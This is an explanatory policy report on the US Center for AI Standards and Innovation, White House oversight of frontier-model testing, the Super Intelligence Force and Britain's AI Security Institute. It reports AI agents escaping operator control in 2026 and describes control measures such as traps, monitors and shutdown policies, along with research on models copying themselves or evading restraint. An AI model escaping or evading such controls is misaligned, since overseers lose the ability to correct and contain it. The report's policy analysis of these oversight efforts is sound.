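OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let CAISI evaluate advanced models. The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from the Biden administration, and EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an online reference page, dates them to August 2024. CAISI announced the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

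Developers mainly give CAISI access to their models, often before release and sometimes with safeguards reduced. CAISI tests the models and tells the developers about the weaknesses it finds. It can also draw on the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies, since its tasks include developing tests with them. Developers may also gain some credit with customers and politicians for allowing outside testing.

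DualChem was produced under an agreement with Scale AI known in US law as a cooperative research and development agreement, which lets a government laboratory and a private partner work on a project together. FedScoop reported that Scale AI contributed staff and experience in building tests, while the government contributed knowledge of the risks and the ability to bring the right people together. Scale AI's Max Fenkell said the company could repeat the exercise in other fields, but that the government must analyse the results and make any policy decisions.

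CAISI has signed a similar agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit. NIST also lists a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, on evaluating AI systems at the purchasing stage. This memorandum may give CAISI a little leverage. Developers have no legal obligations to CAISI, but those that want federal customers have a reason to cooperate with it if it tests products for the buyer.

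CAISI depends largely on developers' goodwill. It cannot compel access to a model or block its release, because no law requires developers to hand over their models or obtain CAISI's approval. If its testers find a serious problem, they can tell the developer and warn other agencies, but others decide what to do about it.

A dispute over two Anthropic models in the summer of 2026 suggests that CAISI's test results can have little influence on government decisions. The Commerce Department used export-control rules to stop foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took the models offline. CAISI is part of the same department, and its staff seem to have tested one of the models days earlier. Yet Transformer found little sign that their results had affected the decision, which it attributed to a struggle among White House officials, cabinet members and business leaders. Two of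 the president's closest advisers then pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

Transformer also noted that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This is weak evidence that CAISI found nothing, because a company may leave out some findings for security reasons and CAISI may have shared its results privately. If CAISI did find important problems in these models, the public has no way to know.

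### Two departures and a halt to publication

CAISI had three heads between April and July 2026. The first was Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher. The White House forced him out after four days, during the administration's dispute with Anthropic. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report which Hindustan Times carried in June, says some officials saw the dispute as the reason. Asia Society also links his removal to his old job.

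An institute that tests frontier models has to recruit from a small pool of people, many of whom have worked for the companies that build them. It is reasonable to object to former employees supervising tests of their old employer's models, but a conflict-of-interest rule could address that. If a past job at a company the administration dislikes disqualifies a candidate, the pool becomes much smaller, and it changes whenever the administration quarrels with a different company.

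The Commerce Department then turned to Chris Fall, who had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science. At about the same time, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director. The Information first reported the invitation in October, in an article that CNA summarised. If that account is right, the White House helped run CAISI from the spring, well before anyone described a new reporting line.

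In May, CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, then took the announcement down. According to the Hindustan Times, White House officials told it to do so while they completed an executive order on testing frontier models. The agreements apparently survived, since Asia Society still listed all five developers in July, but the removal gave anyone checking the government's website reason to doubt that.

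Trump signed the order on 2 June. Within about a week, Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies implemented the order. Internal testing and work with other agencies continued. According to the same report, the dispute was about who controlled evaluations as well as about secrecy. Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over evaluations, and some of their colleagues complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House memorandum on national security, published the same week as the order, named security officials in its section on AI threats and left CAISI out.

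OpenAI sided with CAISI, calling for the centre to have more money and responsibilities and making that case to administration officials. OpenAI already knew CAISI's testers, and the likely alternative was a process run by security agencies that might delay its products. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI czar, worried that excessive testing would slow companies down, whoever ran it.

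The halt was not complete, as assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, still appeared in July. Officials may have made an exception for foreign systems, or relaxed the instruction and later tightened it again, but the government has not explained. NIST's list of AI news shows no further assessment of a named model from then until mid-October, which fits the Associated Press' account of a centre that had gone quiet.

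Fall resigned on 20 July after about three months in the job. The Commerce Department gave no reason, and according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026), the job was always meant to be temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head while continuing to run NIST. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, noted that the vacancy came as Washington was reconsidering how to oversee frontier models. PYMNTS also reported that when the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, it did not name CAISI among the agencies involved.

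In November the centre still had no permanent leader. An acting head can sign documents and keep the tests running, and Raman also outranks an ordinary head of CAISI and can lend it staff from the rest of NIST. But he has to manage NIST as well, and foreign officials can't be sure that he will still speak for CAISI at the next meeting.

Congress began to ask about the missing reports in August, according to the Associated Press. In a letter on 3 August, five Democratic senators made a related complaint and asked the administration to explain how it decided to limit access to advanced models, MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reported. They called its approach "ad hoc and unpredictable", warned that it could drive customers to Chinese models, and asked for a public process based on a law. An answer to the letter would not necessarily explain why CAISI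 had stopped publishing, because the senators were asking about the administration's decisions on models.

### What CAISI still publishes

On 16 October, CAISI published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent escapes its operator's control during training or testing. It wrote them with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and a centre within the National Security Agency. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* explains that in these "control incidents" the agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break its operator's limits. An attacker hijacking an agent would not count.

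Under the practices, operators should restrict an agent's access to networks and tools, plant traps that reveal when it has left its permitted area, and have a policy for shutting it down. After an incident, they should preserve the model and the environment it ran in for investigators, and check that the monitors and shutdown controls work before restarting an agent. Training should begin or resume only when senior managers are satisfied with the level of risk.

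The reporting stage could matter for diplomacy, because a government that promises to warn another about a serious AI incident must first learn of it. Companies are to share details of incidents and near misses with CAISI and the National Security Agency's centre, which gives CAISI a chance to learn of them. But reporting is voluntary, as is having a model tested.

On 24 November, NIST published *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a CAISI draft on how to measure the help a model gives its user. The public can comment until 22 February. Guidance like this does not replace the assessments, because another government cannot learn from it what any particular model can do.

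### A reporting line to the White House

In October, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official told the publication that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two former officials, reported that CAISI's officials had recently been "asked to informally report to an office of the White House", which it did not name.

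The two reports may describe the same change, but in one, people move to the White House and get a new boss, while in the other, they report there informally and keep their old boss as well. In the second case, there may be no document setting out which boss prevails. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions, so the extent of the arrangement remains uncertain.

Critics see a loss of independence and fear that political officials could alter or soften findings on cybersecurity or biological weapons to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in charge of such policy. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice argues that when the administration treats model safety as a matter of national security, secrecy increases and risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights get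 less attention.

The events of the spring and summer make these fears reasonable. White House officials had removed a head of CAISI and stopped its reports without needing a formal reporting line. But these events also suggest that CAISI had little independence to lose. The Associated Press calls it an independent division of the Commerce Department, yet it has no law of its own and its leader has no protection from dismissal. Its staff could keep a professional distance from politics mainly because nobody senior had taken much interest in their work, and this was always going to get harder as their findings became more important.

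Supporters of the change expect CAISI to gain influence, because closeness to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. The dispute over Anthropic's models supports their argument. Fall held technical meetings with the company and administration officials, yet CAISI's findings seem to have had little influence on the outcome. A tester with direct access to the officials who decide on a release is more likely to be heard than one whose reports go through NIST and the Commerce Department. The new reporting line would narrow the expertise-authority gap by bringing CAISI's experts closer to those officials, but it would not give the experts any authority of their own.

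Both readings could be right. CAISI's advice might carry more weight in private while its public findings became less reliable. A foreign government would gain a counterpart who could quickly find out what the White House would accept, but it would have more reason to wonder whether CAISI's assessments of models from its country's companies had passed through a political office first. American officials could reduce that doubt by publishing the test conditions with each assessment, as CAISI did for GLM-5.2.

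The fear of muted findings would look weaker if CAISI resumed its assessments of American models and some of them were unwelcome to the companies. The case for greater influence would look stronger if its budget grew or if an official could point to a decision changed by its tests. The arrangement has not stopped all publication, since the draft on uplift appeared more than two weeks after the Associated Press' report, but that draft is a general guide to methods and is unlikely to embarrass anyone.

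The reporting line also depends heavily on individuals. Cairncross, one of the two officials to whom CAISI's leaders were reportedly going to answer, left the administration around 20 November. Hindustan Times' *Kirsten Davies set to replace Sean Cairncross as national cyber director* cites a Reuters report that he had been fired, and says that Davies, the chief information officer at the Department of War, would become acting director. Raman is also serving as acting head of CAISI, so temporary officials could end up at both ends of this informal arrangement.

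## Who can speak for the United States on frontier AI risk?

A foreign government seeking a US counterpart on frontier AI will probably start with CAISI, because its staff understand the models. But CAISI cannot stop a release or sign an agreement, and the officials who might help with those tasks are spread across at least eight other offices. In July 2026, Asia Society concluded that no single American institution was clearly responsible for model evaluation, release decisions or talks with China on reducing the risks. That conclusion needs rechecking, because three months later President Trump put his intelligence chief in charge of a new task force on AI.

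### Eight offices besides CAISI

Each of these offices has a claim to take part in talks, and each lacks something that the talks would need.

| Office | What it knows | What it may decide | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Finance, and trade talks with China | What to offer in those talks, with the president's backing | Experience with AI; enough staff |
| State Department | Diplomacy and arms control | Little alone; it negotiates wording and channels | Model testers; a named part in the June order |
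| National Security Agency (NSA) | Hacking, both attack and defence | Which models count as "covered frontier models" | A remit beyond cyber |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | Cyber policy across the government | Little alone; it coordinates others | Testers; political weight |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Defence of civilian networks | Binding security directives for federal agencies | Power over AI developers |
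| Energy Department and its National Nuclear Security Administration | Nuclear weapons, and classified tests of models | How to run its own tests | A say over releases; a named part in the June order |
| White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | Research and AI policy | Little alone; it advises the president | A record of work on frontier risks |
| Commerce's export-control arm | Sensitive technology and who wants it | Which foreigners may use a technology | A general power over releases at home |

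Treasury is in the table mostly because its secretary, Scott Bessent, leads the trade negotiations with China that also produced the planned AI dialogue. He can tell a foreign government what the president will accept, which none of the testers can. But his department had little to do with AI before, and Asia Society expected that coordinating everyone who wanted to take part would stretch his small staff. Having a trade negotiator in the lead also makes it easier to exchange a promise on AI safety for something unrelated, such as a lower tariff. That might help close a deal, but the promise might then last only as long as the trade truce.

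On most subjects, the State Department would speak for the United States. Its arms-control bureau is responsible for strategic stability and the dangers of new technologies. But arms control mainly concerns weapons that governments own, whereas private companies own frontier models and expect to profit from them. For this reason, Asia Society doubts that an arms-control approach would work for rules on testing and release. The department also no longer has the special envoy for critical and emerging technology who helped lead the American side in Geneva in 2024.

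The NSA has more influence than the other cyber offices. It both breaks into foreign networks and defends American ones, and its director also commands the military's cyber force. Asia Society thinks an intelligence agency is not a logical participant in the first rounds of talks with China. The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, made a strong bid to lead on frontier models and helped to draft the June order. But its usual work is network defence and ransomware, and frontier models raise many questions unrelated to either.

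The Energy Department and its nuclear agency were the only parts of the government that had regularly run classified evaluations of frontier models, starting with Anthropic's models in April 2024. Asia Society suggests that weapons of mass destruction may be the most promising early subject for technical exchange with China, since neither country wants third parties to gain the capability. Cyber is more sensitive because of American complaints about Chinese hacking and theft of intellectual property. Starting with weapons of mass destruction is sensible, but the people who test models for nuclear risks hold some of the government's most closely guarded knowledge. They could probably agree with Chinese experts on which risks matter, but would have much less freedom to show how they test for them.

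The White House science office, under Michael Kratsios, has mostly promoted AI. It contributed to the 2025 AI Action Plan, and in July 2026 Asia Society saw little sign that Kratsios had focused on governing frontier models. His reported new role in overseeing CAISI may change that.

The export-control arm has the strongest power of the eight, as the dispute over Anthropic's models showed. Its order on Fable 5 was based on a fear that foreign adversaries and other groups might jailbreak the model. But export-control law governs who abroad may have a technology, so it is poorly suited to a model that is dangerous in anyone's hands. It is also an awkward basis for cooperation with a foreign government, because it shuts out that government's own citizens. Asia Society thinks the order may have pushed other countries to look at Chinese open models, which Washington cannot switch off.

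### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May but put it off, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI czar, and from technology executives (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). On 2 June he signed a narrower version, Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register 2026).

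Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* contains the procedure for frontier models:

1. Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They had 60 days, which ran out on 1 August.
2. The NSA director determines when a model counts as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War.
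3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
4. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order's wording on the NSA director is slightly unclear. Read literally, it says that the director decides the threshold, but not who compares a particular model with it. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, interprets the director's authority as including the decision on each model. Either way, a civilian testing centre does not make the decision.

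The order's 30-day period comes before the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does, whereas Mitchell described a review before release. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that offered three would still be within the framework. The order gives the agencies no power to delay the release, whatever they find, and it specifically does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance.

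The law firm Skadden nevertheless thought that the voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), it advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days. Asia Society reports that some opponents fear such oversight and see even a voluntary review as the start of licensing in practice. They may be right that review would become customary, because if every large developer gives the government a month, the first to refuse will have to explain why. But a foreign government cannot rely on this practice as it could on a law.

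The order does not mention CAISI. The agencies developing the benchmark must consult the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, but the NSA director need not consult Commerce about the threshold. Asia Society nevertheless described the security agencies as working with CAISI, and Reuters reported in October that the centre had a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment. CAISI's role therefore seems to be larger in practice than the order specifies. NIST's director is currently also CAISI's acting head, so agencies that consult the director are also consulting the head of CAISI. A permanent head of CAISI would be consulted only if NIST's director brought them in.

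The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued the same week, fits this pattern. Its 15 addressees include the secretaries of state, the treasury and energy, and even the director of the government's personnel office, but not the commerce secretary.

The order's narrow subject is a bigger problem for diplomacy than CAISI's absence. Suppose a friendly government's testers find that an American model due out in three weeks gives useful help with growing a dangerous virus. They can tell CAISI, which can repeat the test if the developer agrees. The NSA's benchmark measures hacking, so the model may not count as "covered", in which case the order gives the developer no reason to offer early access. The State Department can pass on the warning, and the White House can call the company, but none of them can require it to wait. If the testers had instead found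 that the model was good at breaking into hospitals' computers, the government would have a benchmark and an official in charge of the threshold, but still no power to delay the release.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on social media. The announcement followed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with six technology companies that relies on outside auditors to assess the safety of AI systems. In the post, quoted in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, Trump said the Force would coordinate federal efforts to keep America in the lead and would "protect the interests and improve the lives of all Americans".

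Jay Clayton, a former financial regulator and federal prosecutor who became director of national intelligence in August, chairs the Force. The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Department of War's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Vice President JD Vance and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, among the other members, and Carter's (2026) *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* lists Bessent. Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government. Neither article names anybody from Commerce or CAISI, though their lists may be incomplete.

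The Force adopted its charter at its first meeting on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). According to the Hindustan Times, the charter calls for a report to Trump within 120 days on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. The Force is also to consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get past safeguards. These tasks do not include talks with other governments.

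The Force seems to have no powers of its own. Trump did not say what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that Clayton said the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. The first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. The Force's influence comes from the offices its members already hold and from their access to the president. Ferguson can open an FTC investigation whether or not the Force exists, but a company may take a request from the Force more seriously because he is a vice chair.

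At the first meeting, the Force divided its work among three committees. Michael leads the committee on incident reporting, Kupor the one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson the one on law enforcement. A separate group under Clayton and Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, was to oversee the companies' promises under the Accord. In November, the Associated Press reported that the administration had still not said how it would monitor those promises.

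The Force also asked the president's council of science advisers to study three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and control of models and accountability for them. Sacks is to lead the study. He knows the industry well, but his expertise is in technology investment. The study will be more persuasive abroad if its evidence comes from people who test models.

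The Force partly competes with CAISI and partly uses its work. The study covers cyber and biological risks, on which CAISI has run tests for years, and the Force's final report is to deal with standards, which are part of CAISI's name. Incident reporting overlaps more directly. One day before CAISI published its own voluntary reporting practices, the Force assigned Michael to design "early warnings and systemized notifications" from companies to the government. A company that loses control of an agent may therefore have two sets of instructions to follow, and a foreign government waiting for a warning can't be sure who in Washington will be told first.

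The subject is urgent because companies have been slow to disclose incidents. According to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, developers took weeks or months to disclose several escapes by AI agents in 2026, and disclosed some only after independent researchers had found them. At the task force's meeting on 12 November, Michael reported progress on national standards for reporting incidents. Members also discussed how operators of critical infrastructure could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats was due to expire in December.

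The Force may still help CAISI. Mint's profiles of the Force's four leaders mention law, investment and business but no experience of testing models, so they will need technical advice, which CAISI could supply if asked. But under the reported plan, CAISI's leaders would not answer to Clayton, and Cairncross's departure removed the obvious link between CAISI and the Force.

### Does anyone own the question now?

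On model evaluation, Asia Society's claim holds in part. The NSA director has a clear decision to make about cyber capabilities, and the agency has the expertise to make it. The June order narrows the gap between expertise and authority only here, and only slightly, because the NSA's designation places no duty on a developer. Nobody has a similar job for biology, chemistry or models that escape human control. CAISI tests for some of these risks and the Energy Department tests for nuclear ones, but neither can make a decision based on a worrying result.

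Nobody in the US government is in charge of release decisions either, and events since July have not changed this. The Force has not claimed the power to block a model, and the June order does not authorise a licensing system. Export controls are still the closest thing the government has to a veto, but no settled procedure for using them was evident in the dispute over Anthropic's models.

Diplomacy has changed the most. A foreign government can now name two senior people, Bessent for talks with China and Clayton for coordination at home, and both sit on the Force. Clayton partly fits the role Asia Society had hoped a new AI czar would fill, as a focal point between industry, the agencies and other governments. But the Force's charter expires after 120 days, around 12 February 2027, unless Trump extends it. No published rule determines whether Bessent or Clayton would prevail if they disagreed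 about, for example, offering China a notification agreement.

One objection to Asia Society's claim is that governments often negotiate on subjects that no single department owns. A delegation can include diplomats, soldiers and scientists, with the president settling their disputes, so divided responsibility need not prevent talks. But someone has to assemble the delegation and tell each member what they may say, and any promise about private companies needs a law or a contract behind it. In Clayton, Washington may now have someone who could assemble the delegation, but it still lacks the legal power to keep a promise about releases.

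### White House control or an independent body

The case for running all this from the White House is based on speed and the variety of the risks. A single frontier model can raise questions about hacking, disease, trade and military advantage in the same week, and each department sees only part of the problem. An official close to the president can weigh these concerns against each other and tell a foreign government the result. Clayton also has access to what the intelligence agencies know about foreign models. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that the justification for the Force was clear.

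Closeness to the president has drawbacks, though. Lobbyists can use it as well as officials, as the calls before the June order suggest. Counterparts who rely on it are also short-lived, because advisers leave and a president can dissolve a task force as easily as he set it up. In his main job, Clayton oversees the agencies that spy on China, so Chinese scientists may be unwilling, or not allowed, to discuss their tests with his staff. Asia Society's doubts about sending the NSA to the first talks apply to him too.

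Other people would be more likely to believe findings from an independent technical body. The Associated Press compares AI safety with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets standards. AI agents are harder to test than cars. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, told the AP that a tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight may miss a serious mistake along the way, so testers have to examine every step. That takes specialists who stay in their jobs long enough to compare this year's models with last year's.

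Some people question whether the government needs its own testers now that the largest developers are promoting private evaluation firms. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, said this leaves the mission of government evaluators unclear. Private firms may well be good at the work, but a developer can limit their access or stop using them, and another government has little reason to accept that an evaluator hired by a company speaks for the United States.

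Independence would not give a technical body the power to commit the country, and a president who distrusted it could ignore it. It would be most useful as the source of the measurements, with the White House deciding how to respond and announcing the decision. Clayton's preferred comparison supports this division. He has cited the development of financial risk models through discussion between banks and their supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Both supervisors have statutory authority and the power to demand information from the firms they oversee, but CAISI has neither. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of one of the bills on CAISI, similarly complained that the Force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

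## How do the institutes of other countries compare with the US centre?

CAISI has capable testers but little money, no legal powers and only an acting head. The British institute has no legal powers either, but it has far more money, and its director has a defined role in foreign policy. The EU AI Office, by contrast, can require developers to answer its questions and can fine them.

| Body | Host | Legal form | Powers over developers | Latest budget and staff | Who sets its foreign policy |
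|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (United States) | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Unit of an agency, with no law defining its role | None | $10 million a year (November 2026); staff unknown | The president and the officials he chooses |
| UK AISI | Cabinet Office, since July 2026 | Research organisation inside a government department | None | £66 million a year (2025–26), plus £120 million announced in October 2026 for an unknown period; about 200 staff (June 2026) | Ministers; the institute's director works out the aims for AI safety |
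| EU AI Office | European Commission | Part of the Commission, enforcing the AI Act | Can demand documents, test models, order changes, recall models and impose fines | Unknown | The Commission, except on national security, which belongs to the member states |
| Institutes of Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada | Unknown | Some are new bodies, others are existing ones with an added job | None | Unknown | National governments |
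| Australia, France and India | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | National governments |

"Unknown" means unconfirmed. It does not mean that the figure is secret or that the body does not exist.

### Britain's institute moves to the centre of government

UK AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, when Andy Burnham became prime minister and abolished the ministry on his first day in office, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and the cabinet, according to that department's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Burnham also created an AI Taskforce in his own office, with a prime ministerial adviser on AI. His AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, attends cabinet and works in both the Cabinet Office and the new business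 department.

Britain and the United States both brought their AI testing bodies closer to the head of government in 2026. Britain did so openly and gave its institute a new parent department, while the American arrangement is informal.

The British change carries some of the same risk. The institute seems to have little formal protection if a prime minister can move it by announcement, and working so close to him may make it harder to publish awkward findings. But the complaints in July were mostly about disruption. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, called the decision to abolish the ministry "a big mistake".

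Two people of equal rank lead Britain's AI Security Institute. The chief research officer runs the science, while the director runs policy, operations and relations with the national security agencies. According to *Director AISI*, a job advertisement open in June 2026, the director also sets Britain's objectives for international cooperation on AI safety and security, works out how to achieve them, and represents the country to "like-minded governments" and international organisations.

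CAISI's staff also represent their country abroad, but they have not been asked to set its policy, whereas the British director helps to write Britain's. However, "like-minded governments" does not obviously include China, so the director would probably need ministers' agreement before having regular contact with a Chinese counterpart.

In August, UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that Henry de Zoete had become director of the UK institute. He is a technology entrepreneur and long-standing government adviser who helped to set up the institute. The government expects a director to stay for at least three years but cannot require this. A director who stayed that long would give other countries a familiar contact for far longer than any head of CAISI lasted in 2026.

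### Money, people and research

The British institute's budget was £66 million for the financial year 2025–26, according to DSIT's list of research spending. Mint's comment article *AI oversight* said in September 2026 that the government had granted the institute £240 million in 2025. At £66 million a year, that would last just over three and a half years, so the institute can make commitments to partners further ahead than CAISI can.

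The British institute's £66 million budget was worth about $88 million at the July 2026 exchange rate. The Associated Press' comparison puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's. This probably overstates the difference in spending on testing, because the British institute also funds research on making AI systems safer and gives grants to outside scientists. Neither body's overall budget figure shows how much it spends on testing alone.

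In October 2026, the chancellor announced an additional £120 million for the institute, but HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not give the period it covers. If the institute received all of it in one year, its budget would nearly triple that year. Spread over four years, the money would add £30 million a year, an increase of about 45%.

The budget also provided £40 million for a new National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents with AI agents that escape control, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. A foreign government wanting to warn Britain about such an agent might therefore need to contact the new unit, and UK AISI might give only technical advice. Even in a country with a large institute, different organisations may test models and respond to emergencies.

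UK AISI had about 200 staff in June 2026, more than 100 of them technical. Its £66 million is about £330,000 per employee, so salaries can account for only part of the spending. It also has priority access to publicly funded computing worth more than £1.5 billion.

The UK government attracts specialists to its AI Security Institute by adding a "technical allowance" to their basic salary, an arrangement outside the usual pay framework for digital jobs in the civil service. Most technical offers total between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, according to the institute's recruitment notice *Sub Team Lead*. At the highest level, the allowance is £73,475, slightly more than the basic salary of £71,525. The employer's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the basic salary. The institute can therefore pay a researcher far more than the basic salary for the grade without raising everyone else's,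 although the leading AI companies can surely still outbid it.

Many of its senior people came from those companies. In mid-2026 its chief technology officer was Jade Leung, who had led the governance team at OpenAI and was also the prime minister's adviser on AI. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The British government has treated such experience as a qualification, but in Washington it apparently contributed to a head of CAISI losing his job.

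The research programme is broader than CAISI's. Besides testing models, the institute studies:

- alignment, or how reliably an AI system behaves as its makers intend;
- control, or how people can oversee a system that may not be fully aligned;
- autonomy, including whether models can do AI research alone, copy themselves or evade attempts to restrain them;
- the influence of AI on people's views, and how society can become more resilient as AI spreads through critical sectors.

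CAISI mostly measures what models can do and writes guidance. A British delegation can offer a partner both evidence of a problem and some ideas for fixing it. Standards are also becoming part of the British institute's job, since the Treasury lists them among the purposes of the new £120 million in funding.

Outside funders help pay for the institute's Alignment Project, which has awarded more than £27 million to over 60 teams around the world. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Microsoft also gave money, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Because the institute tests OpenAI's models, this is a conflict of interest. The conflict is limited, since the money pays for outside research and not for tests of OpenAI's products, but a Chinese official might still ask about it if the institute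 praised an OpenAI model.

### What changed when "safety" became "security"

The UK institute changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in February 2025, four months before CAISI dropped "safety" from its name. Thian's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* described a shift from building reliable and ethical AI systems to fighting crime and security threats. The institute set up a team to study criminal misuse of AI. In October 2025, it appointed Adam Beaumont, former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, as interim director. MLex's *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director* described the appointment as a further step towards security and defence and away from safety.

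The research programme supports only part of that interpretation. More than a year after it changed its name, the institute still listed alignment, control and autonomy, which are central subjects in AI safety. In 2023 it planned to study bias as one of AI's social effects, but the examples it gave in 2026 do not include bias. The institute seems to have dropped or played down some concerns about fairness while keeping its work on the loss of control.

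The American change went further in foreign policy, because CAISI was told to resist foreign regulation that would burden American companies. Britain did not publicly give its institute such a task, but the institute's new emphasis could still complicate talks with China. Close ties with the intelligence agencies help the institute judge which hacking or weapons capabilities matter and make it easier to exchange secrets with allies. They also give Chinese scientists a reason to be careful about what they tell the institute.

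### Six weeks without certain access

UK AISI needs developers' consent to test models before release. DSIT (2026) reported in July that the institute had secured access agreements with the major frontier developers. However, no law requires the developers to keep giving access, and the arrangement proved fragile in September.

On 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for a limited group of approved partners. American testers got the model, but British testers did not. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left the British institute out of pre-release testing. De Zoete told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access. He also said that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

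Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the British institute until American officials had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior American official said the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure first and had followed this policy with every new frontier model.

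That last claim is hard to assess. The British had tested Astra before its release, which such a policy would allow only if the American review finished early enough to leave them time. The policy may also have been newer or less consistent than the official suggested.

Britain had few ways to respond because it could not order either company to hand over a model. Narayan lobbied for the decision to be reversed, and on 12 October he announced that the institute would again be able to test the leading models before release. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, he said a recent meeting between King Charles and technology executives had helped. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that tests of the latest generation were under way, following work with developers and the US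 government.

Narayan was cautious about how long this would last, telling Bloomberg that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". British access now depends on decisions by the developer and the White House, neither of which Britain controls. A foreign government that wants British testers to check an American model should find out whether the White House has agreed.

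A law could make access more secure, but Britain has not proposed such a law. In October, Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary". The measures announced that day were mostly plans to consider changes, such as using a cyber security bill to introduce reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, pointed out in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no duty on AI developers. Even the reporting rule might apply only to the operators of essential services that an AI system harmed, not to the system's developer.

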